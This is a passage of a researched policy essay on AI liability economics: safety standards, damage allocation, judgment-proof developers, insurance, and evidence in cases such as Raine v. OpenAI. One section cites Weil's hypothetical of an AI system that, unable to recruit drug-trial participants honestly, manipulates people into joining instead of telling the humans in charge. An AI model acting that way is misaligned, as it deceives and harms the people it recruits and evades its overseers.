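Deployers are often firms that adapt a general model to a particular use and sell the result. Legislators can set safety standards for the general model's developer, for the firm that adapts it, or for both. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find that a weak standard for the adapting firm alone can make the final product less safe.

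In their model, the law sets a minimum level of safety for the developer, the firm that adapts its AI model, or both. The two companies agree how to share the revenue, the developer brings the AI model to a certain level of safety, and the adapting firm sees this and adds more. Safer products earn more, and each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. If either company withdraws, both earn nothing. The model does not include accidents or damages.

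In the simplest example, revenue equals the final level of safety, and the two companies have the same costs and split the revenue equally. Without any rule, the developer raises safety to 0.25, the adapting firm raises it to 0.5, and each makes a profit of 0.1875. If the law then requires the adapting firm to reach at least 0.49, the developer can stop investing in safety, even though the product already exceeded that standard. The adapting firm must then add the whole 0.49, which costs almost as much as its share of the revenue. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the final product is slightly less safe than before.

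With the equal split held fixed, a standard of 0.38 would reduce safety by nearly a quarter, to 0.38. A standard below 0.375 would change nothing, and one above 0.5 would raise safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that with these cost functions, some weak standard always reduces safety if both companies receive part of the revenue. In their first example, the standard also reduces safety when the companies bargain over the split after the law is announced.

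In this model, safety standards for both companies can help everyone. If the developer has to reach 0.5 and the adapting firm has to reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. A promise between the companies wouldn't achieve this, because once the developer had raised safety to 0.5, the adapting firm would stop at 0.75, leaving the developer with a profit of only 0.125. The law makes the adapting firm's promise believable, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

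In Tsoy's later supply-chain model, one provider that bears no liability serves several competing firms, and standards for the adapting firms alone don't backfire. A minimum standard has no effect if the firms already meet it. A higher standard makes them do more, and the provider never does less than before. Tsoy attributes the different result to the quadratic costs in Laufer and colleagues' model and its simpler treatment of competition and bargaining.

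The timing of the bargain seems important here. In the earlier model, the companies divide the revenue before anyone invests, so the developer gains nothing by saving the adapting firm money. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests before the parties negotiate the fee. Each safety example the provider collects saves the firms some work, and they pay for part of that saving. Under a stricter standard, the firms have more work to save.

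The provider may still collect too little safety data. Suppose it charges a subscription and has half of the bargaining power, and its data lose value when firms apply them to their own tasks, so that four times as much data is only twice as useful. While the firms do some training themselves, the provider collects a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. A moderate standard for the provider raises the industry's profit in this case, but a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. The firms tend to spend more on safety than is best for the industry, because each wants to take customers from the others.

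Neither paper compares liability rules, but a negligence rule that sets due care only for deployers would work much like a minimum standard for the firm that adapts the model. Whether the developer would then invest less in safety probably depends on how its contract rewards it. A developer paid a fixed share of revenue has more reason to invest less than one that renegotiates its fee after customers have seen how safe the model is.

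### When explainability moves care, and when it moves only blame

These models disagree about whether a developer that pays no damages will invest in safety, and the deployer's information explains much of the disagreement.

| Model | Can the deployer tell how good the system is? | Does a developer that pays no damages invest? |
|---|---|---|
| De Chiara and colleagues | No, only the baseline | No |
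| Obidzinski and Oytana | Yes, but it overrates the system | Yes, too much or too little |
| Laufer and colleagues | Yes | Yes, for its share of the revenue |
| Tsoy | Yes | Yes, but often too little |

Explainability could change the middle column if it shows the deployer how careful the developer was. It could also let the deployer check individual outputs, which gives the developer an argument that the deployer should have noticed the fault. Wei and colleagues point out that manufacturers therefore have a reason to offer explanations, because doing so shifts responsibility to the doctor. In the earlier examples, the developer avoided explainability because it only helped victims prove their claims against the developer.

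To separate these effects in the running example, suppose the deployer can check outputs only if the developer spends $0.3 million on making the system explainable. Suppose also that the developer pays all damages if the system is opaque, while the deployer pays them if it is explainable. The deployer subtracts its expected costs from the price it will pay, so the developer bears them indirectly.

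| System | Developer | Deployer | Developer's cost, including the lower price | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | Careful | Can't check | $3.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Explainable, developer's care visible | Careful | Checks | $2.9 million | $2.9 million |
| Explainable, developer's care hidden | Careless | Checks | $3.1 million | $3.1 million |
| Explainable, deployer sees half the risk | Careless | Checks | $1.9 million | $3.1 million |

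In the second row, explainability leads the deployer to take care as well as the developer, and the developer chooses to make the system explainable. In the third row, the deployer's care replaces the developer's. The deployer expects this and pays less for an explainable system, so the developer prefers to keep it opaque.

In the fourth row, the deployer expects half as many failures as there are, so it subtracts only $1.6 million from the price, although it will bear $2.8 million. The developer now gains by making its system explainable and being careless, and society ends up worse off than with an opaque system. Showing the deployer how careful the developer was wouldn't help, because the deployer would pay only $0.6 million for care that costs $1 million. Polished explanations that increase the deployer's trust would therefore benefit the developer in two ways, by moving the damages to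 the deployer and by making them look small.

Wei and colleagues suggest making the manufacturer solely liable when an explanation doesn't match what the system did and a diligent doctor couldn't have noticed. This would discourage misleading explanations, but a developer whose explanations were honest could still be careless.

A rule that makes liability depend on whether the deployer checked does better in the example. The deployer pays only if it didn't check, and only for failures that a check would have caught, while the developer pays for everything else. Spending $0.4 million on checks then saves the deployer at least $0.8 million in damages. The developer still pays for every failure that the checks miss, so it faces costs of $2.2 million if it is careful and $2.4 million if it is careless. Both take care, which no fixed split of the damages could achieve, and the cost to society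 is $2.9 million. A deployer that saw fewer than half of the failures would skip the checks, but the developer would still be careful.

This rule resembles the third one that De Chiara and colleagues consider, and it has a similar weakness. The court must find out whether the deployer checked and whether a check would have caught the failure. An explanation that the deployer could have read at the time is useful evidence on the second question, but it doesn't prove that anyone read it.

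## Harm larger than the developer can pay

Dividing the damages between developer and deployer helps only if each can pay its share. An accident in the running example costs $100 million. A start-up with $30 million would go bankrupt after paying less than a third of that, and the victims would bear the rest. Lawyers call a party that can't pay what a court orders "judgment-proof".

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that harm beyond a person's assets has no effect on how much care he takes to avoid accidents. Someone with $30,000 has no more reason to avoid an accident that costs others $100,000 than one that costs them $30,000, because he loses everything either way.

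### When strict liability and negligence stop working

Let *A* be the developer's assets, the most it can lose. Under strict liability, a developer with *A* below *H* minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)*A*

instead of *x* + *p*(*x*)*H*. It gains less than society does from every accident it prevents, so it takes less care than *x*\*. The poorer it is, the less care it takes.

In the running example, suppose the developer pays for its safety effort in advance and not out of its assets, *A*. A careless developer expects to lose 4% of *A*. Under strict liability, a careful one spends $1 million on safety and expects to lose 2% of *A*, so it is careful only if its assets exceed $50 million. Under negligence, if the court makes no mistakes, a careful developer owes nothing. Care then saves it the whole 4%, so it is careful if its assets exceed $25 million.

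| Assets | Careless: expected damages | Careful: cost under strict liability | Careful: cost under negligence | Choice under strict liability | Choice under negligence, no court error | Choice under negligence, court catches 80% of careless developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $0.8 million | $1.4 million | $1.0 million | Careless | Careless | Careless |
| $30 million | $1.2 million | $1.6 million | $1.0 million | Careless | Careful | Careless |
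| $40 million | $1.6 million | $1.8 million | $1.0 million | Careless | Careful | Careful |
| $60 million | $2.4 million | $2.2 million | $1.0 million | Careful | Careful | Careful |

A developer with $30 million takes care under negligence but not under strict liability, which is the pattern Shavell found. If courts catch only 80% of careless developers, however, this developer expects to pay $0.96 million for being careless, slightly less than care would cost, so it won't take care under negligence either.

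These limits match the earlier ones for recovery probability, where strict liability needed more than half of all harms to end in payment and negligence more than a quarter. A developer that can pay half of every claim has the same incentive as one that pays half of all claims in full. A legislature can make up for missing claims by multiplying damages, but higher damages don't make a bankrupt developer pay more. The two problems also compound each other. If only 40% of victims collect, a strictly liable developer needs more than $125 million in assets to have an incentive to be careful, and courts would have to award more than that after each accident.

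Judgment-proof developers also release too many systems. For a developer with $30 million, releasing a system that earns $1.3 million is profitable under both rules. Under strict liability, the developer takes no care, and society loses $2.7 million on average. Under negligence, it takes care, but society still loses $1.7 million on average.

### The trillion-dollar accident

The largest AI developers could pay $100 million, but the same arithmetic applies to them when the harm is larger. If every figure in the example were 10,000 times as large, the harm would be $1 trillion and care would cost $10 billion. Strict liability would then lead only developers with more than $500 billion to take care, and negligence only those with more than $250 billion.

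Ramakrishnan uses this effect to argue for negligence over strict liability. In his illustration, a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in property damage, and the other is much more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it has no reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer was careful. He argues that with so much at stake, even a modestly better chance of escaping liability is a strong incentive.

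Ramakrishnan also argues that the liability rule affects who has influence inside a company. Under negligence, a general counsel can tell executives that following best practice may save the company from bankruptcy. The counsel can't make that argument under strict liability when the harm is this large, so lawyers and compliance staff lose influence to people who may care less about the risk. Ramakrishnan admits that real companies are less rational than his example assumes, but thinks the enormous stakes partly make up for this.

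The incentive he describes is limited by the developer's assets. If the developer has $500 billion, a 1% risk of bankruptcy costs it $5 billion on average, so it can gain at most that much by convincing a jury. The safer release reduces the harm to society by $40 billion on average. But if the riskier release earned the developer $6 billion more, the developer would choose it under negligence too.

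A second illustration, in one of his footnotes, has the same problem. In it, a developer with $5 billion could cause $200 billion of harm and can choose among several levels of safety.

| Safety programme | Cost | Risk of the catastrophe | Developer's cost under strict liability | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4.00 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
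| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $0.40 billion |

The comprehensive programme is by far the best for society, but under strict liability the developer chooses the basic one. Ramakrishnan says that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced and comprehensive programmes, but the incentive is too weak for the comprehensive one. If a court that made no mistakes required the comprehensive programme, the developer would do better to ignore the standard and keep the basic programme, at a total expected cost of $60 million. If the court required only the advanced programme, the developer would comply, at a cost of $50 million, and halve the risk. A court can therefore get more safety from a judgment-proof developer by requiring less than the efficient amount, but it would need to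 know how much the developer owns and be willing to hold poorer developers to a lower standard.

Economists also disagree about whether negligence is better than strict liability for judgment-proof parties in general. Shavell assumes that care doesn't use up money that victims could otherwise collect. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* drops this assumption and finds, contrary to Shavell, that strict liability leads to more care. If money spent on testing would otherwise go to victims after an accident, a developer facing bankruptcy gives up less by spending it. In the running example, paying for care out of *A* only lowers the limit for strict liability from $50 million to $49 million and leaves the limit for negligence at $25 million. The effect is larger when accidents are likely. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, covers several kinds of precaution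 and finds that negligence can be worse for society than strict liability, just as good, or better.

Ramakrishnan's argument is therefore strongest for developers whose assets fall in a middle range. In the example, the choice of rule changes how careful a developer is only if its assets are between $25 million and $50 million, and at $30 million it does so only if the court catches more than five in six careless developers.

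### Ordinary accidents and extreme ones

A developer can be rich enough to pay for its everyday accidents but not for a catastrophe. Chen and Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, study this case with partly autonomous products such as self-driving vehicles. The AI can cause ordinary accidents that hurt third parties, as a human driver can. It may also create a risk of harm too large for full liability to be enforceable. The maker decides how much autonomy to give the product and how much to spend on AI safety research.

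Their main result is that courts can improve matters by awarding more than the actual harm after ordinary accidents. In an invented example, a company can automate either motorway driving or all driving. Automating all driving would earn it $3 million more, but would add $1 million of expected harm from ordinary accidents and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fault that crashes the whole fleet at once, causing $10 billion of harm. The extra expected harm to society is $11 million. But if the company has only $500 million, it expects to pay just $0.5 million for the fleet-wide crash. If damages for ordinary accidents equal the harm, it expects to pay $1.5 million in all and automates all driving. If courts awarded more than 2.5 times the harm after ordinary accidents, it would automate only motorway driving.

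Higher damages for harm the company can pay for also discourage it from risking harm it can't pay for, because greater autonomy increases both risks. Chen and Hua find that these higher damages can make society better off even when they reduce spending on research.

Chen and Hua find that liability alone can produce a fully efficient outcome for some kinds of research, such as "balanced" research that reduces the AI's general risk. In the invented case, suppose full automation is worth $15 million to the company, so it should go ahead. Research that halves both risks would cost $1 million. It would save the company $0.75 million if courts award ordinary damages equal to the harm and $1.25 million if they double them, so the company does the research only if damages are doubled.

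Liability can't achieve full efficiency when research targets the extreme risk. Research that halved only the chance of the fleet-wide crash would save society $5 million but the company just $0.25 million. Raising damages for ordinary accidents wouldn't change that, because the research doesn't prevent any. Liability therefore gives the least encouragement to research aimed at preventing rare disasters without improving daily performance. In the version of the paper published in *The Economic Journal*, Chen and Hua conclude that regulation limiting the extreme risk can do better than liability.

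### Charging for near misses

Liability can also cover extreme risks by charging developers for near misses. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Weil proposes doing this through punitive damages. If an AI system causes harm that its developer can pay for, but could easily have caused an uninsurable catastrophe, the developer would pay for that risk as well as the harm. In his example, an AI system running a trial of a drug that may have extreme side effects can't recruit enough people honestly. Instead of telling the humans in charge, it manipulates people into taking part.

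Suppose near misses are ten times as common as the $100 million accident, so that the developer with $30 million has a 40% chance of a near miss if it is careless and a 20% chance if it is careful. It can't pay $70 million of the harm from a full accident, so a court should charge it a tenth of that, $7 million, after each near miss. Under strict liability, being careless then costs the developer $4 million on average, and being careful costs $3 million, including the cost of care. These equal the expected costs to society. The developer therefore chooses to be careful, and it can afford the $7 million charge. Any charge above $2 million would make this developer careful, so the court doesn't need to set the figure exactly.

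A court can impose the charge only if it learns about the near miss. Ramakrishnan's warning that the threat of punitive damages discourages developers from investigating and disclosing dangers applies especially here, because an accident that hurts nobody badly is easy to keep quiet. In the example, the $7 million charge stops working if courts hear of fewer than two near misses in seven. Under current law, US courts award punitive damages for outrageous conduct, such as reckless indifference to the rights of others, so a developer could often avoid them by showing that it had tried to be careful. Some disasters may also have no near misses, because a system could behave well until it can do enormous damage, and a court would then have no earlier accident to charge for.

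### Making other companies pay the rest

The law could make another company pay the damages that a bankrupt developer can't. Shavell suggests extending liability to parties that have money of their own and some control over the one that causes the harm, as the law already does when it holds employers liable for their employees. Some leading AI developers have partners of this kind. In a complaint against OpenAI that Ramakrishnan cites, First County Bank alleges that Microsoft approved the release of one model through a joint safety board while knowing that OpenAI had cut its testing short. A liable partner with a vote on the release can insist on more testing, but one without any control can only add money or withdraw, as the suppliers of implant materials did.

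In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and can't cover the damages, all the other frontier developers should pay the rest. He takes the idea from the state funds through which US insurers pay the claims of a failed insurer. A formula would set each developer's share according to how risky it was, using measures such as its computing power, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI.

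Friedman wants this rule to make developers watch one another. He thinks they would share tools for controlling AI systems, which no company has much reason to develop alone because rivals can easily copy them. They might also agree on safety practices and outside audits. Rival developers understand the technology as well as anyone, while regulators struggle to keep up with it.

Suppose five developers have $30 million each. If one has an accident, the rule makes it pay $30 million and the other four pay $17.5 million each. On average, a careless developer costs its four rivals a total of $2.8 million, and a careful one costs them $1.4 million. Under strict liability, each developer expects to pay $4 million if all are careless and $3 million if all are careful, so the rule gives them a reason to agree to take care. But a developer that breaks the agreement while the others keep it expects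 to pay only $2.6 million, so the agreement will hold only if the developers can see one another's effort and punish a careless member, for example with a fine of more than $0.4 million. No single rival would pay a careless developer to reform, because the rival would save only $0.35 million, while care costs the careless developer $0.4 million more than it saves.

Friedman's formula might give a developer little reason to test more. Doubling its testing would not change its computing power, revenue or number of parameters, so its share of the bill would stay the same. The companies might also use their meetings to agree on weak standards or higher prices. Friedman thinks genuine cooperation on safety would probably be legal under US competition law, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. He also acknowledges that the rule does little if courts rarely hold developers liable.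 Even the whole industry may not have enough money to pay for the largest disasters. He cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

Developers might take more risks if their rivals share the cost. Friedman's main answer is to make the rivals pay only when the responsible developer has nothing left, so that it still loses everything it has. He also considers making them pay earlier, because a developer close to a safety breakthrough might be worth keeping in business, but this would weaken the incentive to take care. If the rivals began to pay once damages passed $20 million, a developer with $30 million would have only $20 million at stake, and even a negligence rule applied without errors would no longer make it careful. Treating the rivals' payments as loans would restore some of the incentive if the developer survived.

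### Compulsory insurance

Liability insurance lets a developer pay for harm far larger than its own assets, but developers whose assets fall furthest short of the harm have the least reason to buy it. Shavell shows that a person with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of liability cover spends 70% of the premium on losses he would not otherwise bear. A risk-neutral party whose assets are smaller than the harm therefore buys no cover, and a risk-averse one buys it only if its wealth is above a certain level.

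The law can require developers to carry liability insurance, as most US states do for drivers. As in the basic model, a fully insured developer is careful if the insurer can see its effort, and otherwise it is careless and pays a $4 million premium. The usual remedy for this carelessness is partial insurance, which leaves the developer to bear some of the loss. It doesn't work for developers with less than $50 million, because under strict liability a developer has to bear at least that much of the loss to be careful.

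The alternative in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) is to admit only parties that own enough to have something to lose. The next table compares society's average gain from allowing the release under the two requirements, using the running example with strict liability and counting only what the release is worth to the developer.

| Requirement | Developer has $30 million, release is worth $3.5 million | Developer has $30 million, release is worth $5 million | Developer has $60 million, release is worth $5 million |
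|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$0.5 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| Full insurance, insurer sees care | $0.5 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Full insurance, insurer doesn't see care | $0 (no release) | $1 million | $1 million |
| Assets of at least $50 million | $0 (no release) | $0 (no release) | $2 million |

Insurance gives the best result in every column when the insurer can observe care. When the insurer can't, the $4 million premium still prevents the release that isn't worth its risk, but the richer developer loses its reason to be careful. The asset requirement preserves that reason but excludes the poorer developer even when its release would be worthwhile. Shavell shows that the best insurance requirement is better than the best asset requirement when insurers can observe care, and that either can be better when they can't.

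Even partial cover can weaken incentives, because the premium leaves the insured person with less to lose. A person with $200,000 who might cause $1 million of harm and buys $500,000 of cover will still lose everything in an accident. But if the premium is $30,000, he has only $170,000 left to lose, so he takes a little less care than he would without cover. Shavell also warns that companies can shield assets from liability, and that requirements like these tend to do harm when the only victims are a firm's customers, who can consider the danger when they decide whether to buy.

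If compulsory insurance covers the whole harm and the insurer can observe the developer's care, strict liability makes the $30 million developer careful and also stops it from releasing too much. Ramakrishnan's argument from insolvency then loses its force in the dispute about negligence, but it still matters where such insurance is missing or insurers can't judge care.

### When an insurer can see safety effort

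Insurers can check some kinds of care much more easily than others. In Shavell's 1986 article, an insurer can easily verify that a power company has installed a safety device but not how well it trains the people who run its nuclear plant. An insurer of AI systems could probably confirm that a developer keeps logs, protects its model weights and has run a given set of tests. Finding out whether anyone took a worrying result seriously would be much harder.

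In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers prevent more harm than their cover encourages. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risk, but the company did not fund the research. Insurers can leave the customer with part of each loss, set premiums according to individual risk, monitor behaviour, refuse cover to customers who don't follow certain practices, and reject claims after gross negligence. They can also pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules. But critics have documented insurers that charged too little to win customers, or that encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information.

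Trout finds that the effect of insurance depends on the customer, the risk, the insurer and the structure of the market. Insurance adds little for small risks or for accidents that hurt a company's own customers, because market pressure already encourages care there. It can help most with catastrophes that strike outsiders. He gives several reasons why frontier developers would underinvest in preventing these, including a race for market share, overly optimistic founders, and safety research that also benefits competitors.

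The earlier paper *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) uses the precedent of nuclear power to explain why insurers would look closely at such risks. An insurer of ordinary accidents can set its prices from past claims without studying how each customer behaves. Nuclear insurers had few past claims, so they had to model how a reactor might fail, and they sent specialised engineers to inspect the plants. The possible losses were also too large for one insurer, so US insurers formed a pool that became the only seller of this cover.

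The lack of competition matters because insurers have less reason to pay for safety research or write safety codes if rivals can copy them. Compulsory cover also lets an insurer give unwelcome advice without losing the customer. The nuclear industry also set up its own inspection body. Trout recounts that this body once got a company's chief executive dismissed by showing the board warnings he had ignored.

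Trout wants similar rules for frontier AI. Developers alone would be strictly liable for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The law would cap liability well above what a developer could pay and require insurance up to the cap. He thinks raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would make developers release less without making them more careful. Nobody would have to pay for harm above the cap, and Trout looks to the government to cover losses that no insurer could.

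Insurers of frontier AI may be unable to tell careful developers from careless ones, despite the encouraging nuclear precedent. Engineers can calculate how a reactor might fail far better than anyone can calculate how a general-purpose AI model might. AI models also change from month to month, so an inspection soon goes out of date. Trout counts novelty, predictability and changing risks among the factors that determine how well insurers do.

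The insurance Trout wants doesn't yet seem to exist. In his 2025 paper, he writes that insurance policies typically exclude catastrophic risks of this kind, and he doesn't expect a suitable insurer to appear unless the law requires cover. Friedman, writing in October 2025, also says only that commercial insurance against AI catastrophes might become available. Trout would like the few major developers to share one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. The members would then pay for one another's disasters, much as they would under Friedman's rule, but their insurer could inspect them and charge careless ones more. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it owned alone, since the developer would still be paying for its own accidents.

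If insurers can set the right price only for a system they can understand, compulsory insurance could also reward explainability. In the running example, suppose an insurer sees the developer's effort only if the developer spends $0.3 million on making its system explainable. If every victim collects, a developer with an opaque system is careless and pays a $4 million premium. Making the system explainable and taking care costs $3.3 million in total, so the developer does that instead. But if only 40% of victims can prove their claims against an opaque system and 80% can against an explainable one, the premium for the opaque system is $1.6 million, while explainability and care cost $2.9 million in total. The developer then keeps its system opaque and is careless, even though it is fully insured.

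## What courts and juries can observe in practice

In the last example, the insurer learned how careful the developer was as soon as the system became explainable. In the models, courts can learn similar things, and many of the results change when they can't. A court has to find out four things.

| What a court has to learn | Where the models rely on it | What a court has to go on |
|---|---|---|
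| How much safety effort the developer made | Any negligence rule | Internal documents, witnesses, hired experts |
| What other developers knew and did | The level of due care, the state-of-the-art defence | Published standards and research, people from the industry |
| Whether more effort would have prevented the harm | Any rule that charges only for avoidable harm | Accident rates, reruns of the system, inference |
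| Whether an explanation is true | Discounts and presumptions tied to explainability | The explanation, logs, reruns of the system |

### How accurately courts judge care

Too few cases against AI developers have reached judgment to measure how well courts assess the developers' safety efforts. The closest substitute is evidence from medicine. In 2006, David Studdert, Michelle Mello and colleagues published a study of 1,452 closed malpractice claims from five US insurers. Doctors read the files and decided whether a medical error had caused the patient's injury. Patients received money in 73% of the cases where it had, and in 28% of the cases where there was an injury but no error.

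The court-error formula uses these two numbers. If courts found careless developers negligent 73% of the time and careful ones 28% of the time, being careless would cost the developer in the running example about $2.9 million and being careful about $1.6 million, so the developer would choose to be careful. The comparison is rough because most of the claims never reached a verdict and the reviewing doctors knew each patient's outcome.

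Missing claims weaken a developer's incentive to take care more than wrong decisions do. In 1991, Russell Localio and colleagues compared hospital records from New York State with malpractice claims and found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence made a claim. At that rate, carelessness would cost the developer less than $0.1 million, while care would cost $1 million. An injured patient at least knows which hospital treated her, whereas the owner of the hacked bank account may not know whose system emptied it.

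Judges and jurors also assess care after they know that harm occurred, which makes the harm look more predictable than it was, an effect called hindsight bias. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested it in 1995 by asking people about a city that could pay for a precaution against flooding. Of those who had to decide in advance, 24% would have taken the precaution. Of those who learned that a flood had then happened, 57% found the city negligent for not taking it. Warning people about the bias made little difference.

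Hindsight makes a court more likely to blame a developer, whether it was careful or careless. If the chance of blame rose from 28% to 60% for a careful developer and from 73% to 90% for a careless one, being careful would cost $2.2 million and being careless $3.6 million. The developer would still be careful, but it would pay more for each release, so the negligence rule would work more like strict liability.

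Internal documents are the best evidence of effort, but a developer may be penalized for having written them. In a study published in 2000, Kip Viscusi gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service a case in which a company had done a written cost-benefit analysis, similar to Learned Hand's test, and decided against a precaution. The analysis didn't protect the company, and companies that had placed a higher value on a life tended to face larger punitive damages. A developer's lawyers might reasonably prefer that its engineers not write down such calculations.

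Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, suggest that courts look at the system instead of the company's files and treat its safety architecture, the safeguards built into it, as a proxy for the developer's care. Like an insurer's inspection, this would show which safeguards exist but little about how seriously anyone took the test results.

Ramakrishnan doubts that claimants will easily find experts to explain this evidence to a jury. Former employees of the frontier companies founded and largely staff many of the leading independent testing organisations, and he thinks many of these people probably still own shares in their old employers. The organisations also need the companies' permission to examine the models, and academics have their own reasons to stay on good terms with the industry. He has no figures on how often claimants have failed to find an expert, so the size of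 the problem is unknown.

### Two accounts of the same tests

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which was running on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. His parents sued OpenAI in California state court that August. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, each side gives its own account of how the company tested the model.

The parents allege that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, moved the launch to 13 May 2024 to beat Google by a day and overruled safety staff who wanted more time to look for dangerous behaviour. This allegedly compressed months of evaluation into a week, an allegation other claimants have since repeated. The parents also criticise the design of the tests. *AI Company Rushed Safety Testing, Contributed to Teen’s Death, Parents Allege*, an article from the advocacy outlet Daily Citizen, reports their claims that OpenAI asked GPT-4o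 one harmful question at a time and that the model got perfect scores in several categories. OpenAI tested GPT-4o's successor on harmful content that came up in long conversations.

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI cited the tests that GPT-4o had passed and a scorecard that it publishes. Its lawyers also said, as The Decoder reported, that the model had directed Adam to sources of help more than 100 times and that he had disguised his intentions. OpenAI added that he had broken its terms by using ChatGPT while underage. According to Futurism's *Terms of Service*, the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that the company had ignored the damaging facts, including that it had rushed GPT-4o to market without full testing.

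The two accounts of the tests could both be true, because GPT-4o may have passed every test OpenAI gave it without being tested on a conversation like Adam's. In that case, the court could establish what OpenAI did fairly easily but would find it harder to decide whether that was enough. In Holmström's terms, a pass is evidence of care only if a carelessly built model would probably have failed the same test.

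An outsider usually starts with what journalists and former employees have revealed, and can demand a company's internal documents only after filing a suit. When Adam's father testified to a US Senate committee in September 2025, for example, he attributed the claim about the single week of testing to public reporting (Raine, 2025).

The conversations are much better documented. The parents say that OpenAI kept comprehensive records of the conversations' themes and could have stopped the conversations or sent them to a human reviewer, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. OpenAI complained that the parents had quoted selected excerpts, and gave the court the full transcripts under seal. OpenAI (2025) later reported that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed. In Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable*,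 Dean Ball had already pointed out that the complaint quotes none of the model's attempts to send Adam to other people for help, though he was sure there had been many. A court with the full transcripts can check whether there were. But the transcripts reveal little about how carefully OpenAI prepared the model.

Neither account appears to have been tested at trial yet, and similar suits are accumulating. A California court has consolidated about a dozen cases against OpenAI with one over Suzanne Adams's killing by her son, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026.

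### What other developers knew

Whether OpenAI should have tested long conversations in 2024 depends on what a reasonable developer would have done then. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that US courts can already use voluntary standards to answer such questions, even though no law requires companies to follow them. It mentions the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Courts can easily consult a written standard, but a general framework can include identifying and measuring risks without specifying that developers should test a model's hundredth reply as well as its first.

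A company can also comply with a standard without being careful. Kierans and colleagues describe research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, where formal compliance let people overlook uncomfortable knowledge. A court that saw only the compliance records would have concluded that the operators were careful.

Claimants will want to use what a developer did after the harm as evidence, such as OpenAI's later tests on long conversations. US courts generally don't admit a later safety improvement as proof of earlier negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make improvements. In 1974, California's highest court decided that the state's version of this rule doesn't apply to strict product liability. If a judge there treated new tests as a safety improvement, a jury might hear about them in a strict product liability claim but not in a negligence claim.

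OpenAI's knowledge of the danger is also in dispute in a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in a mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it couldn't have known his plans, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This argument is close to the defence that Ramakrishnan looked for and didn't find, but it concerns a user's behaviour rather than the model's.

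### Would the missing test have changed anything?

A claimant who proves that the developer was careless must still show that the missing precaution would have prevented her injury. Weil argues that this may be very hard to show because AI models are so opaque, and he considers this another reason to prefer strict liability.

In the running example, this requirement could decide whether victims recover anything. Care cuts the risk from 4% to 2%, so when a careless developer's system causes harm, the chance that care would have prevented it is exactly one half. A claimant in a civil case normally has to show a chance above one half. If courts applied the rule strictly, no victim would ever recover, and the developer would be careless. If care cut the risk to 1.9% instead, the chance would be just above one half, and every victim would recover in full.

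Ramakrishnan replies that courts often don't apply the rule strictly. When a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, the victim can rarely prove that she would have read and obeyed a warning, so some courts presume that she would have. Judges relaxed the rules even further for people with asbestos-related cancers, who couldn't show which manufacturer's fibres had harmed them. The *Zuchowicz* decision applies the same idea to negligence more generally.

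Strong evidence of carelessness also tends to make courts more lenient about causation. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain learned that a crew member was missing and had last been seen more than five hours earlier, but chose not to go back. Nobody could show that a search would have saved the man, but the appeals court held the shipowner liable for full damages. Juries usually deliver a single verdict on the whole claim, so they can let strong evidence on one point make up for weak evidence on another.

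Some doubts about causation remain under any liability rule. A criminal might have managed a cyberattack without the model, and in the Raine case OpenAI says Adam already had a mental illness. Ramakrishnan expects judges to give claimants more leeway on such questions when the developer was plainly careless. He thinks that under strict liability they would either do the same without admitting it or dismiss more cases, though he calls the second possibility speculative.

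His argument that judges don't need to open the "black box" is partly a reply to Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, who warned that trials about automated vehicles would become expensive arguments over obscure engineering failures. If he is right, explainability matters less for proving carelessness than for proving that a particular system caused the harm.

### When the behaviour itself is the evidence

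Ramakrishnan proposes what he calls a behavioural malfunction doctrine, which would let a jury infer carelessness from a model's clearly flawed behaviour. It extends an old rule called *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". In the English case usually given as the rule's origin, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street, and the judges thought the accident was enough evidence of negligence. Many US states have a similar rule for products that plainly malfunction.

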